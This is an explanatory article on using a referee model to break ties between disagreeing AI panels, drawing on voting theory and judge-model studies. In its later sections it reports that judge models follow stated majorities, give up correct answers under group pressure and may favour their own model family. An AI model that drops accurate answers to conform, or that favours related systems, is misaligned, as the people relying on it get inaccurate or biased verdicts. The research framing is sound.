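# Whether a tiebreaker model can settle disagreements between AI systems on claims it cannot verify

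## What a tiebreaker model is asked to do

A tiebreaker model is an AI system that decides between other AI systems when they give different answers to the same question. The systems are usually large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. These models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so someone who asks a technical question often can't tell whether the answer is true. One precaution is to ask several models and compare their answers. Agreement offers some reassurance, although models with similar training can make the same mistake. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the person asking still doesn't know which.

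The models that answer the question form the panel, and the model that chooses between their answers when they differ is the referee, which some writers call an adjudicator or an arbitrator. Typically, a program sends the question to each panel member separately, so that none sees another's answer, and then compares the answers. This is easy for a number or a yes, but harder for free prose, where "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb" may be the same answer in different words. If all the answers agree, the program returns the common answer. If they differ, it sends the question to the referee, usually with the rival answers and the reasons for them. The referee picks one or, if the design allows it, abstains, which means it reports that it can't settle the dispute with the information it has.

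### Two judges and a third on call

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a small version of this arrangement in full, and the published paper, *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), keeps the design under a new name. The system grades other models' answers to factual questions. Two language models each judge whether an answer is true or false. If they agree, their verdict is final. Otherwise, a third model judges the answer independently, and the majority verdict wins. Badshah and Sajjad took the idea from human annotation, where a third expert often settles disagreements between two annotators.

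When the first two judges disagree, the third judge's verdict is always the majority verdict. Each verdict can only be true or false, so if the first two differ, one of them must match the third. "Majority of three" is an accurate description, but it understates how much the result depends on the third judge.

In the main experiment, the first two judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and the third was GPT-3.5-turbo, all now old models. The first two marked 7,500 answers, and the third was needed for 1,318 of them, or 17.6%. That rate ranged from 4.7% on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia to 44.3% on a set that includes fast-changing facts. In one of the most disputed batches, adding the third judge raised agreement with human graders from 0.467 to 0.773 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

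These figures do not carry over to a referee on a specialist claim, because every judge in the design has a reference answer, a correct answer that people wrote beforehand. The judge receives the question, the reference and the answer to be marked, and only has to check whether the answer matches the reference. Even this can go wrong. Mistral 7B once rejected the answer "Hermann Müller" although the reference was also "Hermann Müller", and made up a historical reason for doing so. The referee in a dispute between AI systems has no reference answer, since the panel would be unnecessary if anyone had the correct answer.

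Badshah and Sajjad also tested single judges without reference answers. When Llama 3.1 70B marked GPT-3.5's answers to the Wikipedia questions, removing the references cut its score from 0.977 to 0.566 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The score fell because the judge accepted too many answers. Human graders found 54% correct, while the judge accepted 53% with the references and 85% without them. On a set of trivia questions, the same judge's score barely fell (0.824 against 0.817), perhaps because it could already answer most of the questions. Badshah and Sajjad left a reference-free version of the full three-judge design to future work.

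Newer systems also give judges a reference answer. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used three much stronger judges to grade answers about professional documents in fields such as finance and healthcare. Domain experts first broke the correct answers into 5,414 single statements. The judges never see the source document. They decide only whether a response contains a given statement, which Shaik and colleagues call a "narrower decision". Even so, any two of the three judges matched the full panel's verdict on only 78 to 89% of the statements.

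### Even splits and majorities

The division of the panel's answers is the split, and the referee's position depends on its shape.

When the panel splits one against one, as in the two-judge design, the referee's vote alone decides the outcome. If one of the two answers is right, a referee with no insight into the question will pick it about half the time.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran a test that comes close to this situation. They gave judge models a question with two answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was the correct one. Most of the questions came from business and finance, and professionals from that field had written them and graded the answers. Each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, and a judge that changed its choice with the order scored a tie. Krumdick and colleagues also knew which questions each judge could answer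 when it had to produce the answer itself, and this made most of the difference:

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The figures measure agreement with the human experts, again as Cohen's kappa. On questions beyond its own knowledge, Phi 4 did no better than chance. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer first, its agreement on the questions it had failed dropped further, from 0.30 to 0.16, because it was now comparing both answers with its own wrong one. These judges are a generation or more old, and a current model would fail fewer of these questions. But a specialist claim that already divides a panel of good models may well be one that the tiebreaker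 would also get wrong.

A 2 against 1 split differs in that the majority has already given an answer before the referee begins. The designer could let that answer stand, as Shaik and colleagues do with their three judges. A referee can either confirm the majority, which changes nothing, or overturn it. It can overturn the majority only if the designer gives its verdict more weight than a panel member's, because one more equal vote would make the split 3 against 1 or 2 against 2. The designer therefore has to decide in advance that the referee's verdict is final, and should have a reason for giving it that authority.

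Overturning the majority helps only in a minority-correct case, where the majority is wrong and at least one panel member is right. The split does not show whether a case is of this kind. The referee's input usually does show the count, because it lists the answers one by one or states how many models hold each. Anything in the input that reveals which answer the majority holds is a majority cue. A 1 to 1 split has no majority to reveal.

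### Working it out, checking and trusting

There are three ways a referee could conclude that a claim is true. It could work out the answer from its training or from the data. It could check each step of someone else's reasoning. Or it could trust a panel member's statement, which philosophers call relying on testimony. People often rely on testimony, usually with good reason, because they know something about the speaker. A referee that receives contradictory statements from models with similar track records has much less basis for deciding which to trust.

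The main argument for using a tiebreaker that could not have answered the question itself is that checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 and 97 work. Computer scientists study this difference as the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

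However, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument formally. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is never harder. If a question has many correct answers, checking can be harder, because the producer needs only one and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to judge any answer submitted, including those that are nearly right. For example, a beginner can write a short program that sorts a list, but an expert may need a day to decide whether a stranger's long and peculiar program always sorts correctly.

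For plain facts, the advantage has another source. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish the computational gap just described from a factual one, which resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. To study it, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after each round of training. The models could generally classify a proposed cure as right or wrong before they could name the right one unprompted. With too little exposure to a fact, they could do neither.

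Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models of the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which they asked about past share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models did worst on the lottery numbers, which people write very little about. People often write little about specialist claims too, and a figure from one organisation's private records will normally appear in no training data at all. Davidson and colleagues also trained the models to replace an old answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct. A tiebreaker model in that state could confirm two rival answers if asked about them one at a time.

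A referee also has no working to follow when it recognises a fact; it either has the fact in some form or it does not. Checking an argument step by step is a separate skill, which Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured in *Hard2Verify* on some of the hardest material available. They collected 200 solutions by three leading models to problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. Then 29 models marked steps in the same solutions.

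Pandit and colleagues scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps a checker approves and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A checker that approves everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. The published averages for the Llama model imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps and rejected about 10% of the wrong ones.

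A referee of that sort is little help in a dispute, because it would probably find nothing wrong with either side's working. The referee needs to see the steps and also be able to tell a bad step from a good one. Whether it can depends on both the step and the referee.

### An example: the readmission rate

The following invented case has a 2 against 1 split and a referee from outside the field. A hospital has introduced a new procedure for discharging patients. Somebody claims that its 30-day readmission rate, the share of discharged patients who are back in hospital within 30 days, was at least 1.5 percentage points lower after the change than before it. A data file lists the patients from both periods:

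| | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new procedure | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% |
| After, as the file stands | 800 | 88 | 11.0% |
| After, if model C is right | 700 | 88 | 12.6% |

Models A and B accept the claim. In the current file, the rate fell by 2.0 points, which is more than the claim requires.

Model C rejects the claim. According to C, 100 of the 800 later rows are duplicates of patients who were not readmitted. Deleting the duplicates would leave 88 readmissions among 700 patients, a rate of 12.6%. The rate would then have fallen by about 0.4 points, and the claim would be false.

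The referee has no hospital statistics to show how often files like this one contain duplicate rows, or how large a drop a new discharge procedure usually produces. A program could test C's statement about the 100 rows against the file, but so far the referee has only the statement itself, from one of the three models.

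## When a referee can improve on the majority

A referee that can't inspect the hospital's file knows only that two models accept the claim and one rejects it. Whether it should side with the two depends on how often such majorities are right. If we know the panel's accuracy, we can find that rate with a short calculation.

### The accuracy a referee has to beat

Suppose three panel members answer a yes/no question and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one member makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. A and B agree, and C disagrees. This can happen in two ways. Either A and B are right and C is wrong, with probability p²(1 − p), or A and B are wrong and C is right, with probability (1 − p)²p. The majority's chance of being right is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

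p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p] = p

The majority in a 2 against 1 split is therefore exactly as reliable as a single panel member, because C's vote cancels one of the other two and leaves one. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority in such a split is also right 70% of the time.

Over all questions, a vote of three beats a single model by 78.4% to 70%, but the gain comes entirely from the questions on which all three members agree. These make up 37% of the questions, and the members are right on about 93% of them. The other 63% go to the referee, and on those the majority is right only 70% of the time.

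Now let the referee have the final word, and let its errors be independent of the panel's. In 100 splits, the majority is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The result depends on the referee's own accuracy:

| Referee's accuracy | Wrong majorities it corrects | Right majorities it overturns | Net gain per 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 28 | −10 |
| 70% | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 80% | 24 | 14 | +10 |

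A referee should overrule this panel only if it is right more than 70% of the time on such cases. A referee that is right 60% of the time beats a coin toss but would still make the panel less accurate. The same referee would be useful in a 1 against 1 split between equally good models, where it only has to beat 50%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a referee is useful, because one that always sides with the majority also scores 70% on these splits without changing any answers. A referee improves on the majority only if more than half of its reversals are right. Suppose it leaves 90 of the 100 majorities alone, reverses the other 10 and is right about 7 of them. It gains four answers, even if it has no information about the other 90. Anyone testing a referee therefore needs a good number of cases where the minority is right.

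### What shared error does to the bar

Models with similar training rarely make independent errors. A simple way to include this is to let A and B give the same answer by copying with probability c, and answer independently otherwise. Copying here covers any common cause, such as a mistaken article that both models saw in training. C remains independent. When A and B agree against C, the majority is right with probability

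[cp + (1 − c)p²](1 − p) / {[cp + (1 − c)p²](1 − p) + [c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)²]p}

Dividing top and bottom by p(1 − p) reduces this to [c + (1 − c)p] / (1 + c), which gives the following values:

| Accuracy of each member | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 53% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 57% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 63% | 50% |

At c = 1, A and B are in effect one voter, so the split is 1 against 1. At c = 0.5 and 70% accuracy, a referee must be right more than about 57% of the time to improve on the majority, so the referee with 60% accuracy now helps. But this holds only if the referee's errors are independent of the panel's. A referee from the same model family as A and B may well repeat their mistake, so its agreement with them is very weak evidence that they are right.

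It also matters which two members agree. If A and B give different answers, neither has copied the other. If C then agrees with one of them, the majority consists of two independent members and is again 70% likely to be right. In practice, agreement between models from different developers should count for more than agreement between two versions of one model.

Copying also makes all three members more likely to be wrong together, and a referee that sees only disputed questions cannot correct these errors because the questions look settled. With 70% accuracy and no copying, all three are wrong together on 2.7% of questions. This rises to 5.9% with c = 0.5 and 9% with c = 1.

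*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives an idea of how much judges' errors can overlap. In the study, 16 small models judged whether answers were correct, with the right answer provided. The best model was right 89.55% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 97% by majority vote, yet votes among three of the top judges added only 0.06 percentage points. Some of the overlap may come from the automatic marking, since any error there counts against every judge at once, but the judges must still have made largely the same mistakes.

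Differences in difficulty can produce the same effect without any copying. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each member is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. The average is again 70%. But the members seldom disagree about easy questions, so about 84% of the splits concern hard ones, and the majority is right in only 53% of all splits. If the members were right on every easy question and on 40% of the hard ones, the average would still be 70%, but the majority would be wrong in most splits. A model's average score on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the bar. Collecting past splits with known answers and counting how often the majority was right is a better way to estimate it.

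### Following the majority without knowing the subject

In the copying model, the majority is right at least half the time as long as each member is. A referee that knows nothing about the subject and can't check anything should therefore follow the majority, since neither the minority's answer nor a coin toss is more likely to be right. A program that counts votes would do the same with almost no compute.

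Siding with the majority is the wrong policy if the members are right less than half the time on that kind of question. This can happen when most of the available text repeats an old error, such as a recommended dose that doctors have since changed. If three independent members are each right 40% of the time, the majority in a split is also right 40% of the time, so the minority is the better choice. These questions are hard to recognize because the splits they produce look like any other.

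The policy can also fail when C is a better model than A and B. If C is right 90% of the time and A and B are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, C is right in about 62% of the cases where it disagrees with both. The referee should also stop deferring to the majority once it has good evidence of its own, such as a calculation it has repeated correctly.

### Condorcet's theorem and weighted votes

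These results belong to a theory that began with the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, if voters choose between two answers, make independent errors and are each right more than half the time, the probability that their majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each is right less than half the time, that probability approaches 0.

The theorem gives little reason to trust the majority in a close vote. When voters are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters. A majority of 6 to 5 is as reliable as one of 2 to 1, because opposing votes cancel and leave a margin of one in both cases. A larger panel produces wide margins more often, and those majorities deserve more trust, but its narrow majorities are no more reliable than those of a smaller panel.

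The theorem also does not distinguish good voters from poor ones. If the voters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. A voter who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 and a weight of 0.85. The weight is 2.2 at 90% and zero at 50%. Below 50% it is negative, so the vote counts toward the opposite answer.

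*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts whose accuracies are 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. With the best weights, the fifth expert outweighs the other four together, so the group always follows the fifth expert and is right 90% of the time.

The same rule determines how accurate the referee must be to overrule the majority. In a 2 to 1 split among members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a net weight of 0.85. A referee that disagrees should prevail only if its own weight is larger, which requires an accuracy above 70%. In a 4 to 1 split, the net weight is three times as large, and the referee would have to be right about 93% of the time.

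A referee could also weight the experts' votes instead of voting itself, as Abramowitz and colleagues study. Their judge estimates each expert's accuracy by how often the expert agrees with the judge. Even a judge who is right only 60% of the time ranks the experts correctly, because it would agree with the best expert in the example on 58% of questions and with the weakest three on 52%. The resulting weights are far too close together, but the group's accuracy is still 89.8%. The method needs a record of many earlier answers, because agreement on one disputed question gives almost no information about competence.

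Appointing such a judge means losing a voter. In simulations with accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 100%, three agents who all voted were right 84.3% of the time. When one of the three judged and the other two voted, they were right 83.1% of the time. With four agents, accuracy was 88.0% with a judge and 84.3% without one. Abramowitz and colleagues found that when some agents could be wrong more often than right, replacing a voter with a judge lowered accuracy in almost all cases with evenly spread abilities, because a bad judge gives the most weight to the worst voters.

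The accuracies are also hard to estimate when nobody knows the right answers. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned about models from a judge's marks in this situation. If the judge can only mark answers right or wrong, it can rank the models correctly as long as its error rates are the same for all of them and it is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. But its marks generally aren't enough to work out how accurate each model is, even with unlimited data.

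For example, suppose a referee approves 80% of one model's answers and 70% of another's. If the referee makes no errors, the models are right 80% and 70% of the time. But if it approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the models are actually right 67% and 33% of the time. The first model is still more accurate, but the second model's weight changes from 0.85 to −0.69. The designer needs a set of questions with known answers to tell these cases apart. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows in its main theorem that using a model as a judge can reduce the number of known answers required by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

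### How accurate judges are on disputed questions

Whether a model clears the bar depends on its accuracy when the panel has disagreed, which is usually much lower than its average accuracy.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, measured the difference on mathematics problems, with models that are now old. Eight open models served both as candidates and as judges. A judge read two solutions and decided whether both were right, neither was, or only the first or only the second. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had these accuracies:

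| Problems | Same answer | Different answers | Exactly one answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95% | 70% | 78% |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple choice) | 80% | 57% | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Other judges lost more accuracy, with Qwen 2.5 72B falling from 95% to 56% on GSM8K. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school problems, but the problems two models disagree on still tend to be hard for the judge too.

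None of these percentages can be compared directly with the 70% bar, because the judge had four possible verdicts rather than two, and some disputes included no right answer. The last column is closest to a 1 against 1 split with one right answer, but even there a judge could lose a point by declaring both solutions wrong.

A more serious problem appeared when Stephan and colleagues sorted the disputes by which model was right. When the generally stronger candidate was right, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes came close to 100%, but when the weaker candidate was right, the judges' accuracy was low, often under 20%. The judges behaved as if they gave the stronger model more weight, without being told which model it was. Style may be part of the explanation, because Stephan and colleagues could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the language, such as part-of-speech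 sequences. Following the stronger model is a good policy on average, but a referee that does so will miss most of the cases in which a weaker member is right and a stronger one wrong, and a designer might want a referee for those cases. Stephan and colleagues recommend having the judge model solve the problem itself and taking the majority of the three answers.

The judge's own knowledge also limits its accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues' kappa figures for GPT-4o correspond to about 89% accuracy on questions it could answer itself and 65% on the others, in a forced choice between a right and a wrong answer. The conversion is rough because their judges could also declare a tie, but it puts GPT-4o well above a 70% bar on the questions it could answer and below it on the rest.

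There is less evidence from specialist fields, and it doesn't directly measure tiebreaking. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) questioned whether model judges, which agree well with people on general instructions, also do so on tasks that need expert knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

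Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer and much larger tests in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each question many times and then rank batches of its answers, with their explanations, from best to worst. Because the same model answered and judged, the share of its attempts that were right also shows roughly how well the judge knew the question. When that share was very small, the judge placed right answers above wrong ones less often than chance would. Its ranking improved steeply as the share rose, and was halfway between chance and its best level at a share of about 15%. The pattern held even when every batch had exactly two right answers and six wrong ones, so it was not caused by the judge seeing more right answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, the halfway point was 29%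 for multiple choice and 37% for open answers.

Explanations helped the judge only slightly. Ji and colleagues took 713 batches in which right answers were outnumbered and measured how often the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one. It did so 65% of the time with the answers alone and 68% with explanations added, so it apparently relied mostly on its existing knowledge. When the explanations were attached to the wrong answers, the figure fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Bad explanations can therefore hurt a referee that lacks knowledge of the field much more than good ones help it.

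### Referees and votes on the same questions

Ji and colleagues also compared judging with voting. They drew 81,390 batches of eight stored answers to 16,278 questions and applied different selection rules to the same batches. An answer picked at random was right 42.5% of the time, the most common answer 63.8%, and the judge's first choice 69.0%. The best results, just under 71%, came from a rule that counted votes but gave more weight to answers the judge had ranked highly. This is similar to the log-odds rule, which also combines the judge's opinion with the votes as evidence.

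The judge's advantage over voting depended on how common right answers were. When fewer than 12.5% of the attempts were right, picking the judge's top-ranked answer beat voting by 6.0 points. The judge ranked answers badly on the hardest of these questions, but voting almost never succeeds when right answers are so rare, so even poor ranking could beat it. In the middle range, the gain was 7.9 points. When more than 62.5% of the attempts were right, the judge did 3.2 points worse than voting. Without the answer key, the judge can't determine which of these ranges applies.

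The judge's first choice beat voting by 13.5 points when each batch had two answers, but the difference had disappeared when it had 16. For batches of six answers or fewer, the extra calls cost between 10 and 39 US cents per thousand additional right answers, because the judge was a cheap model and read each batch only once.

These results probably overstate the judge's advantage over voting somewhat. To vary the answers, each prompt asked the model to consider one option, in rotation, though it could choose another. This spreads out the wrong answers and may make right answers rarer than in ordinary use, which makes voting less accurate. The effect may be largest for a second model, Mimo v2.5, with its reasoning switched off. Voting among 16 of its answers was right only 20% of the time, while DeepSeek's choice among them was right 58% of the time. With reasoning on, the figures were 62%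 and 65%. Each batch also came from repeated attempts by a single model, so the results are weak evidence about a panel of three different models.

Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, found that majority voting among three different models did better than a referee model. The models screened 66,622 titles and abstracts for studies relevant to 28 medical reviews. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash each judged whether an abstract met the review's criteria. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read their answers and reasons and gave its own verdict. The method the paper calls majority voting averaged the three models' scores instead of counting their votes.

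The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the relevant studies come near the top of the list and has a maximum of 1:

| Method | Reviews of treatments | Reviews of diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models | 0.462 | 0.341 |
| Adjudicator gives the verdict | 0.427 | 0.284 |
| Adjudicator's grades weight the three models | 0.452 | 0.345 |

Adjudication cost more than 14 times as much as averaging. The adjudicator ruled on every abstract, including those on which the three models agreed, so the comparison doesn't isolate tiebreaking. Averaging three scores also produces finer distinctions than a single verdict, which helps in a ranking task. Still, the adjudicator did better when it graded the panel than when it replaced it, which fits the theory of weighted votes. On the treatment reviews, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash performed about equally well on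 their own (0.395 and 0.389), but the Gemini adjudicator named the Gemini model best in 45% of cases and the GPT model in 14%. The adjudicator may prefer its own model family, although the study can't rule out other reasons.

Beating the vote is not always enough. The designer could also drop the panel and ask only the best model, and Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, derives the condition for that comparison. Let M be the average quality of the panel's answers, O the expected quality of the best answer among them, and μ the quality of the best single model. A selector's skill s runs from 0, for a random choice, to 1, for always finding the best answer. The panel with its selector beats the single model if

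s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

For example, if the best model scores 80, the panel averages 74 and its best answer averages 84, then s must exceed 0.6. The selector must be better when weak members lower M, but it can be worse when members fail on different questions, which raises O. Maryanskyy calls this the selection bottleneck and estimates the threshold at about 0.57, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.65, from a pilot with eight tasks.

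That number deserves little weight because the models that selected the answers also scored their quality. In the main experiment, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, and three other models chose the best answer to each. The chosen answers beat those of a single model 81% of the time when the three selectors did the scoring, but selectors will naturally approve of their own choices. When Maryanskyy brought in two models that had taken no part in the selection, the win rate dropped to 61%. With a third, which declared nearly every comparison a tie, it was 50%, or no advantage. No human scored the answers, and many tasks, such as writing fiction or drafting a policy, have no single correct answer. The inequality is still useful for thinking about a panel, but its threshold for factual disputes is unknown.

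### When no panel member is right

A selection rule can only choose among the answers it receives. Ji and colleagues measured this limit by having five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash separately answer 2,450 difficult medical questions. A majority vote was right 41.1% of the time. Letting the copies read each other's answers before a judge decided raised this only to 42.2%, at more than twice the cost. A selector that always picked a right answer when there was one would have reached roughly 55%. A better referee could therefore have improved on the majority, but on the remaining 45% or so of the questions, none of the five answers was right.

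When models split on a strict yes/no claim, one side must be right, but when they disagree about a number, they may all be wrong. A referee may not notice this, since Stephan and colleagues found that judges had the most trouble when both solutions were wrong. In the hospital example, A and B put the fall in the readmission rate at 2.0 percentage points, and C puts it at 0.4. If the file also leaves out patients who were readmitted to another hospital, both figures may be wrong, and choosing between the three models would not reveal the error.

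## How the size of the majority sways the referee

Suppose the referee in the hospital case accepts the claim, as models A and B did. It may have been swayed by the two-to-one majority, either because the count was stated or because the same argument appeared twice in different words. But if its training was similar to A and B's, it may instead have made the same mistake on its own, and would then have accepted the claim even without seeing the panel's answers.

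The referee sides with the majority whether it is following a majority cue in the input or making the same error as the majority. A designer can remove the cue, but this won't correct a shared error, which calls for outside evidence or a referee with different training.

### Telling a majority cue from a shared error

A tester can separate the two causes by changing the input while keeping the question and the arguments the same. The simplest way is to hide the counts, so that the referee sees each answer once, without names or numbers. If A and B give the same argument in different words, the tester also has to merge them, because the repetition would reveal the count. The tester can also swap the counts, telling the referee that two models rejected the hospital claim and one accepted it, or ask for the referee's own answer before showing it the panel's.

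| Test | Referee that follows the cue | Referee that shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the counts | Sides with the majority less often | Verdict stays the same |
| Merge repeated arguments | Sides with the majority less often | Verdict stays the same |
| Swap the majority label | Moves to the other answer | Verdict stays the same |
| Ask for its own answer first | Often differs from the majority | Matches the majority |

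Most referees will probably make some mistakes because they see how many systems gave each answer, and others for different reasons. Suppose a referee judges 100 cases where the minority is right, and picks the wrong answer in 70 when it sees the counts and in 55 when it doesn't. The counts then account for about 15 of the 70 mistakes. Models often change their verdicts when they judge the same input again, so the tester should also run each input twice without changing it and count how many verdicts differ.

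### Judges that read a stated majority

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judge models, all now old, for bandwagon bias, the tendency to follow a stated majority. The judges compared 150 pairs of answers, then compared them again with an added sentence such as "90% believe that R1 is better". They kept between 61% and 79% of their verdicts. As a control, they also judged the unchanged pairs a second time, and kept between 86% and 93%. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 (61% against 92%) and smallest for GPT-4o (79% against 93%).

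These figures count every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the stated majority, so they only indirectly measure how far the judges followed it. The size of the stated majority made little difference. A judge that used the percentage as evidence should give more weight to a large majority than to a narrow one, so these judges seem to have reacted mainly to the mention of a majority.

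In the same study, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to look for sources of bias in the judging prompts. It spotted the majority sentence every time, although that sentence had changed about 36% of its own verdicts. A separate check of the referee's input could therefore catch stated majorities before the referee reads them, though repeated arguments would be harder to catch this way.

The pairs came from preference data, where both answers may be acceptable and slight pressure can change the choice. This may happen less in factual disputes. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models still showed bandwagon bias and three other biases, but they resisted them better than the ordinary models on factual questions.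 Special instructions reduced any of the four biases by at most 14% on the factual data, and asking the judge to reflect on its verdict reduced them by at most 16%, so telling a referee to ignore the majority is unlikely to be enough.

Bandwagon bias also looks large compared with other biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports how seven kinds of cue shifted judges' scores on nine datasets. The bandwagon cue lowered scores the most, by an average of 1.56, and the next largest average drop was 0.94.

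### Models that give up a right answer

None of these tests shows that the judge knew the right answer before it saw the majority. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, checked this by first having each of 11 models answer 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions alone. Each model then answered again after six other agents had all given the same answer, which the experimenters had chosen. If a model was right alone but wrong in the group, a shared error can't easily explain the change.

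Five of the models show how widely the results varied:

| Model | Gave up a right answer when the six were wrong | Took up a right answer when the six were right | Gave up a right answer when the six were right but had earlier been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95% | 99% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29% | 56% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | 36% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 29% | 43% |

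Qwen2 7B followed the group almost regardless of what the group said, so as a referee it would add almost nothing to a vote. The larger models followed the group less often, and they adopted its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. This could mean that they weighed the answers, but they may just have been less sure on the questions they had got wrong alone. The largest models from five series changed an average of 23.5% of their right answers to wrong ones when all six members of the group agreed on a wrong answer. Some of these answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the group.

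The last column of the table comes from a longer exchange, in which the six agents were wrong in several earlier rounds and right in the final one. Llama 3 70B had mostly kept its answers when the group was wrong, but in this exchange it abandoned 70% of its right answers, apparently because of the group's earlier errors. A referee that sees a log of past disputes could make a similar mistake and reject a good answer because of which system gave it. The log can be useful evidence about accuracy, but a program can turn it into weights more reliably than a referee that reads it in the conversation.

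Newer models have replaced all of these. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured how the effect grows with the size of the group in six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They used ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the blank 100 times, which showed the words it preferred. It then chose between four words, again 100 times, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the same word. That word was always the one of a chosen pair that the model had picked less often alone, so the majority's choice went against the model's preference.

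When both words were among the model's own earlier answers, one participant raised the share of choices for the less preferred word by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points. With ten participants, the share rose least for Claude Opus 5.5, by 33 points, and most for Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 73.

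The effect depended even more on whether the group's word was plausible. Among words the models had never written, ten participants shifted the choice by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and by zero when it was far. If referees behave in the same way, a majority will sway them most when both answers look reasonable, as they often will to a referee from outside the field. But choosing a word for a sentence is very different from judging a specialist claim, because two words can both fit well, and then following the group does no harm.

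A referee may be right to move toward the majority, because the number of panel members that chose an answer is evidence. But the designer can't see how much weight the referee gave that number, or whether it allowed for errors the panel members share. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of research on model judges, recommends hiding majority opinions so that the judge considers only the answers. The designer can then add the votes with a fixed rule, such as the log-odds weights, so that they affect the decision only once, with a known weight.

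### How AgentAuditor merges repeated reasoning

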